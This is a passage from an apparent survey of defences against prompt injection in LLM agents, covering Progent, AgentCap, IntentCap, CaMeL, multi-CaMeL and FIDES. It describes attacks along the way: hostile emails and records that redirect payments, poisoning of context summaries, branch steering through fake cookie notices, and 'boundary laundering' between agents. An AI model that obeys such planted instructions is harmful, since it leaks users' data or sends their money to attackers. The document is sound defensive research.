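The new permissions in step 2 came from an email, which is also how an attacker would try to get them. Progent therefore treats any loosening of the rules differently from a tightening. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

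*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this without using the model. A change that doesn't pass this check needs a person's approval or must be permitted by a setting the operator chose beforehand.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a significant loss of utility. The software approved every loosening of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mostly shows that the model wrote good rules, because the test had effectively switched off the guarantee about loosening. With the first set of rules alone, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first set and every loosening, none succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were loosenings, so the person had few to review.

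Progent did somewhat worse on a second benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, where attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent independently.

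### Who chose the payee?

Limiting an agent to the right tool doesn't help when the attacker changes only one detail of a legitimate action. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and a hostile transaction record supplies the attacker's account number. The rules have to allow a payment because the user asked for one.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where the account number came from. The system issues a signed token for each approved call. In the sample banking policy, a token is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. The system refuses the token if the payee appears only in untrusted text, but allows a payee that also appears in the user's request. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4.

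The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o succeeded for three reasons. Some were meant only to produce a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't catch. In others, the policy didn't require a check on the argument the attacker changed, or didn't mark the field containing the attacker's value as untrusted.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, extend the idea to every part of a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. In their system, IntentCap, each part of the permission has a single permitted source:

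| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the two files, the repository and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps for extracting and reporting |
| Tool descriptions | The form of a valid call and the credentials it uses |
| Results gathered during the task | The contents of the tables and the text of the report |

If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the software rejects the call because a PDF may never supply the repository's name. The rule also catches innocent mistakes, such as an agent reading a table heading as the name.

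Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap let no unsafe ones through. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, IntentCap accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that distinguishing between the sources matters, but the events were recordings. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and leave live attacks to future work.

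### When a summary replaces the user's words

Systems that derive permissions from the user's request need an accurate record of what the user said. Long sessions make this difficult because agents run out of room for the conversation. The software then performs *compaction*, which uses a model to summarize the earlier turns, and continues from the summary.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) observed 1,108 automatic compactions in two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. A system such as Progent would treat that summary as the user's request, even though a model wrote it and may have repeated text from hostile documents.

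In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A hostile transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. A later summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then derives new rules from that summary and allows the transfer.

Progent usually writes its rules once per session, but Fei and colleagues changed it to write new rules for every request. They did this because the agent completed only 12% of second tasks when the rules were fixed at the first request, compared with 68% when it got new rules. But after compaction, the changed version gave almost no protection in their main test with a small summarizing model. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 with no defence.

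When stronger models write a summary, they often flag planted commands but rarely flag planted facts. In one test, the user had given the correct account for the rent, and a hostile notice listed a different account as plain data. Rules derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

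A better summary can't fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that the rules accept an account from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that they accept one from a forged record. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only text,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ *TV*

where *TV*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the legitimate and forged texts differ. If the attacker imitates a real record perfectly, *TV* is zero, and the system must accept both equally often or refuse both equally often.

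The fix gives the agent and the rule writer different inputs. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged during compaction. The agent still reads the summary that compaction produces, but the rule writer receives only the tagged messages. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions for that request, so an attacker can interrupt the work but not shape the rules. In 40 attacked sessions with this fix, no attack succeeded.

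The fix assumes that the user's messages contain only the user's own intentions, so it treats text the user pastes from a hostile website as the user's own. If the user says "pay the account in the invoice", the system also needs a way to verify who sent the invoice.

### Who writes the rules?

*Capability* checks of this kind enforce whatever rules they receive, including bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Suresh and Gao found such a mistake in a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, using a program that analyses policies before use. Two rules conflicted, so no agent could delete a customer's record, even when it should.

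Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies by hand from the benchmark's task descriptions, but an operator seldom has a complete list of what users will ask for. A model can write rules for each new request, though it has to predict what the task will involve. Suresh and Gao found that with GPT-4o, Progent's agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks and theirs completed 78.35%, because Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate arguments that the model hadn't predicted. They were comparing a competitor with their own system, which had the advantage of policies written for those tasks. But CapScope, which also uses a model to set limits, had the same problem. Two of its repairs failed because the model didn't allow edits to the source code.

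A model can reasonably draft the rules if it sees only trusted text and ordinary software enforces them. Letting the model loosen the rules after it reads untrusted text is riskier, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also warns. Progent's solver will detect the change, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it.

### The Rule of Two

Operators who can't write detailed rules for each task can limit broad combinations of powers instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and advises that an agent have no more than two of them in a session:

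- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only if a person approves its actions or the operator has another reliable way to validate them.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes that leak nothing, such as replacing the email address on a customer's account. Meta describes several ways for an email assistant to comply, such as reading mail only from trusted senders, or sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The Project X agent with two references meets the rule in the second way.

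The rule is easy to apply because it leaves out detail. One project's emails and an entire mailbox both count as private data, though leaking the mailbox would be far worse. Meta therefore calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, and cautions that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

Meta's own support assistant, which it launched widely about five months later, appears to have had all three properties. It took messages from strangers, had power over user accounts and could trigger password resets. The rule calls for a reliable check in such cases, but in the Instagram takeovers the check on email addresses failed.

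### Needs that emerge midway

An agent often needs another power partway through a task. Meta allows an agent to change its combination of powers during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. This suits research that ends in a private report, but not a task that must end by sending something out.

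*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes temporary permissions for programming agents. In its example, an agent is changing how one part of a program handles delays and finds that it must also edit a second file, which the task's written contract already lists as something it may request. The paper's system, Portico, grants access through a temporary reference and cancels it when the tests pass. In ten trials, the agent tried to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended. Portico blocked every attempt, while an otherwise identical system without cancellation allowed all ten.

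This limits how long an attacker can exploit a permission, but the contract's author still has to foresee what the agent will need. If the second file weren't in the contract, Portico would deny access to it, however good the agent's reason. The operator can then let the task fail or ask a person, who has to judge whether the task or an attacker created the new need.

### Harm within the permissions of the task

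Even with perfect rules, an attacker can misuse the permissions a task requires. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Progent allows the purchase because it is within the rules. Bouras and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read one file and write to another can copy secrets from the first to the second. An agent allowed to run a project's tests also runs the project's code, which an attacker may have altered.

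Checking the source of each argument narrows this gap for payees and addresses, which the user can usually specify in advance. It helps less with the text of the report on Project X, which has to come from the emails.

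## What does splitting the agent into two models achieve?

Splitting the agent into two models stops a hostile email from determining which actions the agent takes. One model plans the work without reading outside text, and another reads that text but has no tools. The email can still change the data used in the planned actions. In the Project X example, it can't make the agent write to a stranger, but it can make the agent send the manager a false report.

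### Willison's proposal

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided an assistant into three parts:

- The *planner model* takes the user's request and chooses tool calls. Willison calls it the privileged model.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text. It has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
- The *controller* is ordinary software. It talks to the user, runs both models and carries out the tool calls.

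The controller must never show the planner free text from the quarantined model, because a hostile email could make the quarantined model repeat planted instructions in its answer. The planner instead handles such text *by reference*, using a name such as $VAR1 while the controller keeps the text itself.

With this design, the Project X task would run as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
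2. The planner requests a search for emails about Project X and names the result $VAR1.
3. The controller runs the search and stores the emails. It tells the planner only that the search has finished.
4. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller gives the emails to the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2.
6. The planner requests an email to the manager, with $VAR2 as the message.
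7. The controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary and sends the email.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to send a private message to an outside address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write text. The planner never reads the email, so it chooses the recipient at step 6 using only the user's request.

The email can still make the quarantined model write that Project X is on schedule when it isn't. The controller will then send the false report to the manager from the user's account.

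Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the planner. An attacker might get the email put in the wrong category, but can't send the planner a new instruction this way.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. It also depends on users not pasting hostile text into their requests. A summary displayed by the controller might persuade the user to copy private data to an attacker's website. It might also contain an image that sends data out, as in EchoLeak, so Willison would restrict links and images.

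### Which actions happen, and with what data

The two outcomes in the Project X example reflect the difference between control flow and data flow. An agent's *control flow* is which tool calls it makes, in what order and under what conditions. Its *data flow* is how values move from one step to the next, as when a summary becomes the text of an email.

In the notation introduced earlier, an ordinary agent draws each action from a model whose input includes *Tr*, the record of everything the tools have returned. A two-model agent can instead write its whole plan *π* at the start:

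*π* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *D*)

*a*ₜ = *π*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the user's request, *D* is the set of tool descriptions, and each *v* is the result of an earlier step. Outside text enters only through the *v*s. It can fill a slot in a planned call or determine which of several planned branches the software follows, but it can't add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. In Willison's version, the planner chooses one step at a time, but the protection is the same as long as the planner receives only the names of the results.

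The guarantee holds only if *p* and *D* are trustworthy. A hostile tool description, like the one Invariant Labs wrote for its adding tool, would reach the planner directly.

A fixed plan resembles a parameterised database query and has the same limitation. Quarkslab's parameterised query still returned the wrong patient's record, and an agent with a sound plan can still send a document to the wrong address.

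Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in Willison's design in 2025. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address as Bob's. Every step then runs as planned, and the attacker receives the document.

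### CaMeL's program and tags

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to control the data as well as the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described it as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. It works in four stages:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language.
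2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes its tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model to extract a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that someone wrote in advance. The policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

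A program for the Project X task could be as short as this:

```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
report = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=report)
```

In Bob's case, the tag on the address shows that it came from the meeting notes. A policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other. The system would then ask the user before sending the document to the attacker's address, but the user would still have to notice that the address isn't Bob's.

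The tags on permitted readers also help with Project X. If the manager isn't allowed to read one of the emails, the interpreter can refuse to send a report that draws on it. No tag can establish that the report is true:

| What the hostile email attempts | Ordinary agent | Two models | CaMeL with suitable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a private message to an outsider | Possible | Blocked, since the plan has no such step | Blocked |
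| Send the report to an outsider | Possible | Blocked, since the user named the recipient | Blocked |
| Show the manager a Project X email meant only for the user | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Give the manager a false account of the project | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly did not aim to prevent misleading summaries. Later researchers have also found gaps in how its interpreter tracks data flow.

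Splitting the agent can improve privacy. Willison relays the designers' suggestion that the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner would then see the user's request but not the emails.

### The price of planning first

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

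Splitting the agent reduces task completion much more for weaker models. Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and it completed 29.97% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% without a defence. The planner has to write a working program before it sees any tool's output, so it must decide in advance how to read that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output format, as CaMeL's designers had done.

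Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved its utility. An operator could leave the checks off and still have control-flow integrity, but the agent would then have no protection against a false address or account number.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval from the incident response team. If the planner forgets the approval step, CaMeL may carry out a long and expensive analysis before it refuses the last call. Their extension checks the program before it runs, against rules such as

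*Always*(*isolated*(host) ⇒ *approved*(host))

The software converts the program into a finite map of the states it could reach, and searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. It sends any such path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. This method can also enforce requirements that can't be expressed as a check on a single call, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. Rules that depend on a particular value, such as an address the agent has yet to look up, still can't be checked until the program runs. The map also simplifies loops, so the software may reject some safe programs.

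### Simpler designs for narrower tasks

Many agents don't need a program writer and an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that all follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
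|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | The values the planner passes by reference |
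| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data in the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The lookup made before the removal |

Map-reduce limits the harm that one document can do to the others. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate, isolated model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause itself to be wrongly included, but it can't make the agent send a different file. The Project X agent could use this approach by summarizing each email separately and having ordinary code join the summaries. A hostile email could then falsify its own entry in the report, but not the entries for other emails.

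Context minimization deals with a hostile user, whereas the two-model designs trust the user. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to get it to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

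Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to give up some generality, and they work through ten applications to show how much. They consider three of the patterns suitable for an email and calendar assistant, but recommend only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar code and documentation.

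### When the text decides the next step

A fixed plan works when the planner can specify in advance every action the task might need. Suppose a user wants an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. The planner writes a program that calls the quarantined model to check whether the email requests a meeting. If it does, the program extracts the date and time and adds the entry. A hostile email can create a false appointment, but it can't make the agent send mail. If a policy treats a calendar entry based on a stranger's email as risky, the user also has to approve it.

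No such plan exists when a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, because only the email says what the tasks are. The planner could read the list, but the list would then control the plan. It could instead prepare a branch for every task Alice might plausibly assign, but the agent would fail on any other task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data.

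AgentDojo contains few tasks that expose this limitation. *AgentDyn* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan mid-task. CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on work where such changes are common.

Wen and colleagues' system, AgentSys, relaxes the separation so that the main agent can revise its plan after each tool call. Before each call, the main agent must specify the fields to be returned, such as a name and an email address, and the type of each. An isolated worker reads the tool's output and returns only a structured answer, so most of the outside text never reaches the main agent.

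With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.36% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, compared with 30.66% without a defence. Isolation accounted for most of this reduction. When Wen and colleagues removed the other safeguards, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, although the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

AgentSys can't offer CaMeL's guarantee, however. The software checks only that the answer has a valid format, and a field for a name can hold any text, including an instruction. Workers can also request further tool calls, and a language model decides whether to allow the risky ones. That model sees only the user's request and a record of the calls, though, without the tools' raw output.

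### Agents that operate a screen

Foerster and colleagues built a version of CaMeL for agents that use a computer through its screen, in which the planner never sees the screen. Such agents normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, so they seem to need the flexibility that a fixed plan takes away.

The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it expects. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch and clicks or types. About half of each plan is fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt.

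| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Foerster and colleagues tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of a large commercial model and improved a small open model by up to 19%. For both figures, a task counted as complete if any of several attempts succeeded, which assumes someone can pick out the successful one.

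The 57% comes from giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five attempts at each of 109 tasks, which appear to be the ones it had completed without isolation. With one attempt, it completed 28%. The small model, UI-TARS, scored 29.0% with isolation and three attempts, compared with 24.4% without isolation. Its results imply a score of about 22% with isolation and one attempt, so isolation probably lowered its performance slightly.

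These results still show that many screen tasks are more predictable than they look. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models scored within about three percentage points of one another. Better planners should therefore narrow the gap. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

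The attacker can't add actions to the plan, but can try to control which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a click to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can allow or block an email based on the recipient's address, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had reported. Their attacks got past both checks. Stricter checks also caused false alarms on harmless pages.

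### Agents that instruct other agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that assigns tasks to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a group can be insecure even if every agent runs CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A database agent fetches the details, and a notification agent can send Slack messages and email. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The attack then proceeds like this:

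1. The database agent returns the records. Its planner never reads them.
2. The coordinator's program has a quarantined model summarize the records. The coordinator's planner doesn't read them either.
3. The program inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treats that sentence as its user's request, so its planner reads all of it, including the planted instruction.
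5. The planner adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches another. The notification agent becomes a confused deputy because it can't distinguish the coordinator's part of the request from the attacker's. SearchLeak exploited a similar mistake, in which Copilot treated the text in a link as the employee's own request.

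They also prove that the problem is general for groups arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes orders from one parent. If any agent in the group has a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, it can put the data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can put it into its next instruction to that agent. The proof assumes that agents can freely pass results into later instructions.

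Their fix, multi-CaMeL, removes that freedom. Each request from one agent to another consists of a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the coordinator would ask the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, and pass the summary as a variable.

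Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo that divides each workplace's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
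| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL separately in each agent prevented nearly all of the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. The improvement from 0.2% to zero therefore comes from a handful of cases. It matters more than its size suggests because AgentDojo's attackers weren't trying to exploit the boundary between agents, and an attacker who knew about that boundary could target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded against GPT-5.5, so its score without any defence doesn't show that it is immune.

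Most of the lost utility came from CaMeL itself. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents usually failed because partway through a task they needed a step the plan didn't include. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

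Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any data policies, so multi-CaMeL's zeros reflect control-flow integrity alone. An attacker could still falsify the summary that Julie receives, or steer the program into a branch the planner had written for another case. The design also assumes that each agent has a single parent whose instructions it can trust. Agents that share a memory or message one another as equals have no such parent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave those arrangements to future work.

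## What does tracking information flow guarantee?

Tracking information flow guarantees that an agent's tool calls obey fixed rules about where their data came from and who may read it, even if a hostile email has taken control of the model. Ordinary software labels the data, carries the labels through every step and checks them before each call. In the Project X example, this can stop the agent from sending private mail to a stranger, but it can't establish that the report to the manager is true. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In FIDES, the best-known design for agents, it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

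### Labels that combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the method its mathematical form. Most security mechanisms of the time controlled who could open a file, but not where its contents went afterwards. Denning proposed giving every piece of data a security class, which researchers now usually call a label. The model needs two things besides the labels themselves:

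- An *ordering*, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, which means that data with the first label may flow to a place with the second.
- A *join*, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the label for anything computed from both. It is the least restrictive label that both may flow to.

Denning argued that rules almost have to have this structure, called a lattice, to be consistent. For example, if the rules let a program store *a* + *b* in a file but not *a* alone, a programmer could set *b* to zero and store *a* anyway.

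The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one, so anything computed from both kinds of data is untrusted. The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret", and anything computed from both public and secret data is secret.

A label can also list people. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. For a summary of both, the permitted readers are

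{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The summary might reveal the second document to A or the first to D, so neither may read it. If the same sets list the people who could have written each document, the join is a union instead:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Any of the four could have influenced the summary. Combining data therefore never makes a label less restrictive.

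### How one email taints a conversation

The label of an agent's conversation is the join of the labels of all its messages. The model's response gets the same label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced it. Some researchers have tried to narrow the response's label by finding the messages that mattered and regenerating the response from those alone, but FIDES uses the label of the whole conversation.

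Suppose the Project X agent finds two emails. A colleague sent one to the user and the manager, and a stranger sent the other to the user alone. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and in their main test they treat the text of every email as untrusted. The labels then change like this:

| Step | Integrity of the conversation | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
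| The user's request arrives | Trusted | Anyone |
| The mail tool returns the colleague's email | Untrusted | The colleague, the user and the manager |
| The mail tool returns the stranger's email | Untrusted | The user |
| The model requests an email to the manager | Untrusted | The user |

From the second step on, everything the model requests counts as untrusted, even if both emails are harmless. This rule is Biba's low-water-mark policy with a list of readers added, and like that policy, it makes useful work hard once the agent has read its mail.

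### The two rules in FIDES

FIDES runs an ordinary agent loop with labels attached. When the model requests a tool call, four things happen:

1. The software labels the call itself and each of its arguments separately, because they may come from different places.
2. It checks those labels against the policy for that tool.
3. If the call breaks the policy, the software refuses to run the tool and reports the refusal to the model, which can try another approach.
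4. If the call passes, the software runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and whatever data the tool read.

One rule covers *consequential* actions, such as payments. If ℓ₀ is the integrity label of the call and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are those of its arguments, the tool may run only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted

The other rule covers calls that send data to someone. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* is the set who would receive it, the call may go ahead only if

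*R* ⊆ *S*

The rule about readers doesn't prevent prompt injection on its own. A hostile email could still make the agent send a message, though only to people already allowed to read what the message contains. The rule about trusted actions alone permits a leak if the decision to send came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended to share the information.

The policy Costa and colleagues tested allowed an agent to send an email if the call satisfied either of the two rules. In the Project X example, an agent that had read both emails couldn't send the private message to an outsider, because the request was untrusted and the outsider wasn't a permitted reader. It couldn't send the report to the manager either, for the same reasons. If it had read only the colleague's email, it could have sent the report, because the manager was among that email's recipients.

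### Hiding what would taint the conversation

FIDES gets the report to the manager by keeping the planner model's conversation trusted. It borrows variables and the quarantined model from Willison's two-model design, but it hides a value only when showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. A timestamp from the mail server could stay visible, for example, while the email's subject and body are hidden. The task then goes like this:

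1. The user's request arrives. The conversation is trusted and public.
2. The planner model asks for the emails about Project X. The software stores their text in a variable labelled as untrusted and readable only by the user. The planner model sees just the variable's name, so the conversation's label doesn't change.
3. The planner model asks the quarantined model to summarize the variable. The summary inherits the variable's label and goes into a second variable.
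4. The planner model requests an email to the manager, with the second variable as the message. The call and the recipient are trusted, but the message is untrusted and readable only by the user.

Whether the software sends the email depends on how the operator has written the rule:

| Condition for sending | Result |
|---|---|
| The call and all its arguments are trusted | Refused, because the message is untrusted |
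| The call and the recipient are trusted | Sent |
| The recipient may read the message | Refused, because the stranger wrote only to the user |
| Either the call is trusted or the recipient may read the message | Sent |

The first condition would stop a hostile email from falsifying the report, but it would also stop every accurate summary of outside mail. Costa and colleagues tested the last condition. It treats the user's request as permission to share, so the agent can show the manager an email meant only for the user. An operator could prevent that by requiring both a trusted call and a permitted recipient, as they did for adding people to calendar events.

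The planner model can also open a variable and read it, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the rules restrict what the agent can do next. A hostile email might take control of the planner, but a payment the planner requested would still fail the check, because the check relies on the labels and doesn't depend on the model resisting the email.

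### Answers limited to yes or no

Sometimes the planner model needs a small amount of information about an untrusted text to choose its next step. In the earlier calendar example, that information is whether an email requests a meeting. The planner can query the quarantined model and limit the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this limit as the quarantined model generates its answer, a technique called constrained decoding.

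Willison's design already let the planner model see restricted answers of this kind. FIDES can also record the limit in the label. A label then includes a type, and the types have an ordering of their own:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can allow an action based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but block one based on untrusted free text. In the calendar example, the planner model can then read the one-word answer and still add the meeting.

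A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is three bits for eight options. That leaves very little room for a planted instruction. The attacker can still turn a no into a yes, however, and ten yes-or-no answers could together carry ten bits.

An email's contents can determine which job an agent chooses from a fixed list, for example whether it schedules a meeting, forwards the message or sends an out-of-office reply.

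### The 2025 test with GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o. They used a fixed attack whose text named the agent's tools. The utility figures here are for runs without attacks, averaged equally over the four workplaces:

| Agent | Genuine successful attacks | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
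| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks alone were enough to stop the attacks, since they worked equally well on the basic agent. Hiding text in variables was not enough on its own, because without the checks the planner model could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. Hiding text did make the agent more useful when the checks were on.

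The gain was uneven. Under the checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent in the Slack workspace (47.6% against 20.0%) but fewer at the travel agency (41.0% against 73.0%). Many travel tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks rarely stopped the basic agent. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68.0% of the travel tasks and averaged about 61% overall.

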